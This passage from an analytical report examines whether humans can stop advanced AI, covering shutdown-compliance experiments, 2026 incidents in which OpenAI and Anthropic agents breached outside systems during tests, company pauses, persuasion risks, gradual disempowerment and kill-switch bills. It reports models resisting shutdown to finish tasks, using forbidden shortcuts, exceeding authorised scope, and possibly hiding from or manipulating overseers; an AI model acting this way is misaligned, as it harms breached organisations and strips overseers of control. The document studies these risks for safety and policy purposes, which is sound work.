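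A model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage, but if it guards against this by doubting shutdown requests, it may ignore genuine ones. Fable 5 almost never stopped for a false request, but without a signature check it also ignored nearly a quarter of genuine requests. With the check, it complied with every genuine request. Some apparent resistance is therefore reasonable caution, which developers can reduce by giving models a way to identify their operator.

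Caution doesn't explain all the failures, since 61 per cent of those in the sessions with real developers came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The most common reason the models gave in those sessions was that the task came first. Across all three settings, cancelling the task produced the fewest failures, perhaps because it leaves nothing to finish.

The requests asked for the model's cooperation, but an operator can normally end the process without it, so these figures don't show that operators were unable to stop the models. Biyani and colleagues also recorded only the response to a single request and blocked any commands the model issued. The tests measure a model's disposition to cooperate, which would matter more if people lost more direct means of control.

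*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) looked at a wider range of behaviour. It gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. Some shortcuts interfered with shutdown or cost controls, and others involved taking extra resources. Models used a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, so they took shortcuts in about 17 per cent of their runs, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight models.

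Telling models that success was critical had little effect. Blocking the approved procedure, so that only the forbidden shortcut would complete the task, raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. This fits the idea that models resist mainly when they can't finish the task otherwise. Researchers have also begun to test whether models protect other models from shutdown, though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe that work as a stress test rather than a measure of ordinary behaviour.

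### What today's behaviour says about a wider gap

Among current models, resistance to shutdown doesn't clearly rise or fall with capability. The most capable models in the maths experiment resisted most, but in the signature-check tests GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 failed to comply in at most 0.3 per cent of responses in any setting. The models also differ in training, and the experiments used different tasks, so neither result shows how a wider capability gap would affect resistance.

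Low failure rates are also less reassuring when one failure could be permanent. A system that passes 1,000 tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3 per cent. That hardly matters if an operator can end the process anyway. But if the system could escape control for good the first time it refused, and each request carried an independent 0.3 per cent risk of refusal, the chance of at least one refusal in 200 requests would be 45 per cent.

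A more capable system may also be better at recognising tests. Suppose we think there is a 50 per cent chance that a system would accept shutdown in real use. If a system that wouldn't accept it would pass our test only 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises our confidence to 91 per cent. If such a system recognises every test and always behaves well in one, a pass leaves our confidence at 50 per cent. Biyani and colleagues' recorded developer sessions help here, because AI judges found them about as hard to distinguish from real use as real conversations were. A far more capable system might notice differences that those judges missed.

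The tests also miss manipulation, the behaviour that a wide capability gap would make easiest. Biyani and colleagues note that a model that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would count as fully compliant. They gave models goals only through instructions, so their results don't show how a system would behave if it had acquired a harmful goal in training. Thorstad, unlike Krakovna and Kramar in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), expects good behaviour in training to carry over to new situations. Current experiments support him when the setting changes modestly, but they can't test a change as large as a system becoming more capable than its overseers.

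### Training a system to accept shutdown

Training for corrigibility uses the corrective signal, which is a judgement power, but corrigibility may be one of the easier things to train because anyone can see whether a system stopped. Thornley has suggested that the preferences he proposes for AI systems would be easier to instil than full agreement with human values, because developers can observe the length of a run directly and the rule is simple enough that it might carry over to new situations. If he is right, people could reward the correct behaviour even in a system whose work they couldn't follow.

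Even so, they would need to know whether the lesson had carried over. The correction by Cullen and colleagues shows how easily a measurement can mislead. The order of the options distorted their results, even though they were studying small models and simple choices.

The ban on manipulation is much harder to train. To reward honest advice and penalise manipulation, an overseer has to tell them apart. If a system argues that a shutdown would harm hospital patients, she must know whether that is true and whether the system has left out anything important. When the capability gap is wide, she may be unable to judge either, and may reward whichever argument she finds most convincing.

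Developers could train for corrigibility while the gap is still small and their ratings are reliable. That may be enough if the gap is bounded and later training doesn't undo the corrigibility. If the gap is unbounded, they would have to train or test for corrigibility again in each new generation, and each time they would be less able to recognise manipulation. An earlier corrigible model could help, but developers would then depend on its judgement, as in nested oversight.

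## Whether people notice in time and are willing to stop a useful system

A system that accepts every shutdown request will keep running if nobody makes one. Several times in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had to notice that their own models had done something they shouldn't have, and then decide whether to stop work. These events are weak evidence about far more capable systems, but they show how long noticing can take and what kind of evidence has led a company to stop.

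### How long discovery took

From 11 to 13 July, during an internal evaluation, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. On 18 June, OpenAI's agents had also gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, and the company knew of this in August. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

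OpenAI was much quicker in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet. It restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. So it must have paused training on 20 September, the day of the incident.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | Delay | When the public knew |
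|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal access | 18 June | August | 6 to 10 weeks | 10 September |
| Hugging Face attack | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start | 21 July |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | By 30 July | Up to 4 months | 30 July |
| Research model's internet access | 20 September | Apparently the same day | Under a day | By 25 September |

The capability gap probably did little to cause these delays. A security engineer who sees a record of a break-in can usually recognise it, so in the slow cases probably nobody was looking at the right records. Companies can fix that with better monitoring, and OpenAI may have done so before its faster response in September. A system whose harmful acts looked like ordinary work would be harder to catch, because people could read the records and still see nothing wrong.

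The table also includes only events that somebody eventually discovered. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after the July attack and has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. It also reports that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal system that could have let hundreds of agent actions go unmonitored. The two groups don't appear to have claimed that agents used it.

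Such reviews are slow because there is so much to read. METR's August investigation of the Hugging Face attack found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person reading one item a minute for 40 hours a week would need 29 weeks to read them all. In practice, investigators would depend on AI tools to search the material and pick out what mattered.

People can also notice an attack without knowing whose system to stop. In RAND's exercise, officials facing a cyberattack by rogue AI agents badly needed to know who was responsible. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had the records of its own agents and still took a week after the attack ended to connect them to it. An outside government would have had less evidence. If it suspected a foreign state, it might have prepared sanctions or retaliation when it needed to contact OpenAI. A legal order to shut a model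 down has to name the company that runs it, so the order can't go out until someone has identified that company.

### Pauses, restarts and withheld releases

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra*, a post about its leading model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic described its pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

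| What stopped | What it followed | How long | Did the evidence take understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training of models meant for release, and its largest planned training run (August) | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Little for the attack, much more for the hacking ability |
| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and some riskier training (August) | The disclosure of its models' breaches | Several weeks | Little |
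| General access to Astra's full hacking abilities (September) | Tests of those abilities | No end date | Yes |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most capable models (20 September) | A research model's internet access | 11 days | Little |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | Tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | No new date | Some: testers had to define the scope and recognise departures from it |

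Press accounts differ on what prompted the September pause. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links it to earlier activity on government websites, while The Straits Times links it to the research model. Either way, people could see that something had gone wrong without understanding how the model worked.

The record partly supports people who expect companies to act. OpenAI paused twice in three months and gave up a planned release, probably losing sales as well as time. But most of these stops were short. They affected training, testing, internal use or a product not yet on sale, and none took away a service customers already relied on.

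*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), a press release from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, describes the clearest case of a government stopping a model. It states that the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. That decision rested on an assessment of what the models could do, so it required understanding them. The press release was promoting a bill to give the government clearer powers, so it may overstate how awkward the existing ones were.

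Deciding to restart a system is harder than deciding to stop it. In September OpenAI could stop once it saw that a model had access it shouldn't have had, but to restart it had to judge that its repaired defences would hold. It set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and reported no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The test was sensible, but it would miss any flaw the agents failed to find or withheld. Later in October, METR and Redwood said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the weaknesses they had reported. OpenAI therefore restarted largely on its own judgement.

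Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause before any of this happened. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it intends to have for more capable models, had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

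Its August pause shows that it could still pause after the change. But the old pledge was more demanding, because it could have required a long halt if safeguards were judged inadequate, even before anything had visibly gone wrong. The August pause followed real breaches and lasted weeks. A wide capability gap makes a precautionary pause more important but also harder to justify, since the developer would have to act on evidence that it only partly understood.

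### Services that depend on the system

Suppose that stopping a system costs C, and that stopping it prevents a loss of L if the system is dangerous. An official who wants the lowest expected loss should stop it when the probability of danger is above

C / L

If interrupting a trial costs $20 million and the possible loss is $10 billion, the person in charge should stop the trial when the probability of that loss is above 0.2 per cent. If hospitals and banks come to rely on the system and stopping it costs $1 billion, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. She then needs much stronger evidence to justify stopping it, even though the switch and the danger are the same.

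If she started with a 1 per cent estimate of danger, she would stop the trial without further evidence. To stop the established service, she would need evidence 11 times as likely to appear if the system were dangerous as if it were safe. A wider capability gap makes such evidence scarcer, and the more useful the system is, the more evidence she needs. Dependence, which Sourbut treats as a reason systems become hard to unplug, therefore makes it harder to decide to stop a system well before it affects the machinery.

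How much an organization loses by stopping an AI system depends partly on preparation. A hospital loses less if it has kept an older model running as a backup, or kept staff who can still do the work. Maintaining either backup is expensive while the main system works, so a manager under pressure to save money may drop it. Anyone who later wants to stop the system would then need a stronger reason.

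### Competitors who continue

A developer that pauses alone bears all the losses from the pause but removes only part of the danger. Suppose five companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance that at least one does is 9.6 per cent. If one company stops for the whole year, that chance falls only to 7.8 per cent.

A short pause does little harm to a company's competitive position. If the length of task that rivals' models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 7 per cent during an 11-day pause and eightfold during a year-long one. This may be why the companies were willing to pause in 2026, and why Anthropic made a longer pause conditional on having a lead.

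Company leaders say they would accept a slower pace if others did too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that two chief executives then told the UN Security Council they were willing to slow down, a day after President Trump told the General Assembly he wanted no part of international AI regulation. Such statements are easy to make, but they suggest that companies see competition as an obstacle no company can remove alone, which is an argument for binding rules.

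### Persuasion

People deciding whether to stop a system may ask it for advice or read reports it wrote. The system often has the best information about how much would be lost by interrupting it. If it overstated that loss by a factor of five, by mistake or on purpose, the official in the example above would wait until the probability of danger reached 50 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

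The donations matter because they show that people acted, rather than just reported a changed opinion. The result is also some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. It doesn't refute the prediction, since giving to a good cause may not be against the giver's interests. A willing donor is also in a very different position from an engineer who has orders to stop a model, knows that it might argue back, and can consult colleagues first.

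Rules can protect some decisions from persuasion. A company could forbid the people who can shut down a system from discussing a shutdown with it, or require a shutdown after certain events regardless of anyone's arguments. But the people who write those rules or later ask for an exception would still be open to persuasion, as would the customers and politicians who pressure them.

### Gradual disempowerment

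All of this assumes there is a moment when people could stop. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control without such a moment, and without any AI system trying to take control.

They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI can do this work better or more cheaply, each institution has a reason to replace people with it. People then have less to bargain with.

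The changes also reinforce one another. Firms can spend their AI profits on lobbying for favourable laws, and governments that tax those firms depend less on taxing wages. AI-written media can make both developments seem normal. Countries that rely on oil revenue are a rough precedent, because a government that doesn't need taxes from its citizens can often listen to them less.

If this is right, the notice step fails because people give up control through a long series of sensible decisions, with no break-in to discover. The decide step fails because anyone who refuses to automate falls behind. The access powers might all remain formally in place. Ministers could still order a system off, but doing so would stop wages, food deliveries and the courts, and few people would remember how to run them.

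In an online discussion of the paper, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubted that this would happen if developers could cheaply make AI systems behave as intended. People with such systems could ask them what was happening and have them defend their interests. Owners of capital could remain in control through AI representatives even if they did no work. Another objection is that pensioners in many democracies have considerable political power despite doing little paid work.

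The example of pensioners is less reassuring than it looks, because pensioners vote in states that still need workers, and many of those workers expect to retire. Greenblatt's objection is stronger, but it assumes that people can tell whether their AI representatives are loyal and competent. That ability is a judgement power, so those who expect such powers to weaken won't accept the assumption. The objection also offers less reassurance to people who own little and can't pay for a representative as good as their employer's.

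How far disempowerment goes may depend on whether the capability gap is bounded. If it is, and people stay better than AI at some work that institutions need, they keep some leverage. An unbounded gap would eventually leave them with only the rights that others choose to respect. No evidence from 2026 can settle how far disempowerment will go, because the early years of a gradual loss of influence would look much like ordinary automation.

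### The AI Kill Switch Act

Legislators have mostly focused on ensuring that an off switch exists and that someone has authority to order its use. The most detailed US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July.

It covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement leaves out the newest models. A model that first went on sale in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so the rules might not cover its developer for that model until 2028. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so it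 could close this gap by treating successive models as one technology.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as reducing the system's compute, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would carry out the government's orders, so the government would not have a kill switch of its own.

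Of the four access powers, the bill provides for shutdown, compute allocation and deployment decisions, but not for deleting weights. A company that received an emergency order would have to preserve the weights and the system's operating records.

The department could issue an emergency order if it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and would have to comply in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

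The bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million for defying an emergency order. A company that barely met the revenue threshold would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system, so it could hardly afford to disobey. A company that earned $40 billion a year would take in about $110 million a day and could pay the fine out of revenue. The attorney general could also take such a company to court.

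### Which triggers people can observe

The bill lists four kinds of covered incident, the last of which has several examples.

| Trigger | What people can observe | What takes understanding |
|---|---|---|
| The system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction | That it kept running | Whether it interfered or simply malfunctioned |
| Its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | The deaths and most of the losses | Whether the system caused them |
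| It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Very little if the concealment works | Nearly everything |
| Loss of control: it gains access to its own weights without authorisation | Access records, if they are intact | Little |
| Loss of control: it changes safety restrictions without authorisation | The changed settings | Whether somebody had authorised the change |
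| Loss of control: it pursues a goal its developer did not intend | Some of its actions | What goal, if any, explains them |

Deaths and damage are the easiest triggers to observe, but an order to stop the system that waits for them comes too late to prevent that harm. Concealment by the system could give much earlier warning, but officials can act on it only if the system hides something poorly or investigators understand the system well. The most useful triggers may be events such as unauthorised access to weights, which investigators could detect in a reliable log before any harm occurs and without understanding the system's reasons.

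The bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after they became aware of it. This deadline wouldn't shorten delays like the longest ones of 2026, which occurred before companies were aware of the incidents. The bill would also require companies to be able to stop a system, but it wouldn't require the monitoring they would need to know when to stop it.

The bill also excludes anything that happens within "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would therefore cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to that attack. A lawyer for the department could argue that the break-in took place on another company's real servers, outside any controlled test, but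 OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue the opposite. Anthropic's breaches also happened during tests, so the bill might not cover much of what went wrong in 2026.

Under another clause, a violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for paperwork, but read literally, the clause could also excuse a shutdown mechanism that failed during an emergency.

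### Other proposals and where they stand

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch, but companies would decide whether to use it. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Kennedy tried to pass it by unanimous consent on 16 September and Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. His worry that the bill would cover too much seems fair for a mandate with loose definitions, but less fair for one limited to a few very expensive models.

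If the company decides whether to stop a system, the decision falls to the people who know the system best and lose the most by stopping it. A government department would know less about the system but also have less to lose. California's proposal tries to combine the two approaches by having the developer act first and the state step in if the developer can't or won't.

California's kill switch proposal began with an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) reported that the order asked officials and experts to recommend changes to state law but did not require a switch. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. The recommendations came out on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI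 kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that they would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut those systems down and to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, shutdown plans would cover training runs and autonomous agents as well as public services. Companies would prepare the plans with their cloud providers, and independent experts would test them regularly. A state order would stay in force while a company appealed. The report also says that a model already running on independent outside servers is hard to disable, and that a full shutdown would be a last resort.

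California would also do more than the House bill to help people notice problems in time, because independent auditors would test models throughout training and deployment. The auditors' independence is a weak point. CalMatters quotes Rif Saurous of METR telling a state hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The panel suggested that officials rather than companies might assign the auditors.

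In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could then act before any harm occurred, but they would have to judge a danger that hadn't yet appeared. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent systems and pause work on the most powerful models until a new department had written safety rules. Companies that broke the ban might have to surrender their technology for destruction, which is the one access power that the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out.

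This is where the main proposals stood on 26 November 2026:

| Proposal | Who decides to stop a system | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, after a covered incident | In a House committee; Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends on 3 January |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | Paul blocked the fast route in September; the ordinary one stayed open |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce, on imminent catastrophic risk | Before the House; one sponsor outlined a revised version in November |
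| Sanders and Casar's ban | Congress, by default | Announced in September, with little chance in the present Congress |
| California's recommendations | The company first, then the state | Draft legislation exists; no law yet |
| United Kingdom | No new shutdown power proposed | No frontier AI bill in the government's September update |

Any US bill that doesn't pass by 3 January will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, where Democrats will control the House. Lieu will then be part of the party's House leadership, which may improve his bill's chances. His office cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. Fewer might support using that ability on a system they needed.

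California may act first. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reported that Newsom wants legislators to act before he leaves office. They return on 7 December, so they have little more than two weeks of the 30 days he gave them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Federal law could limit what the state does. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reporting, but the revised version would let stricter state laws stand.

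The British government has so far declined to legislate. A week after its September update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Without new powers, ministers who wanted to stop a dangerous model would have to rely on existing law and the company's cooperation. If the model ran in an American data centre, they would probably also need the US government's help.
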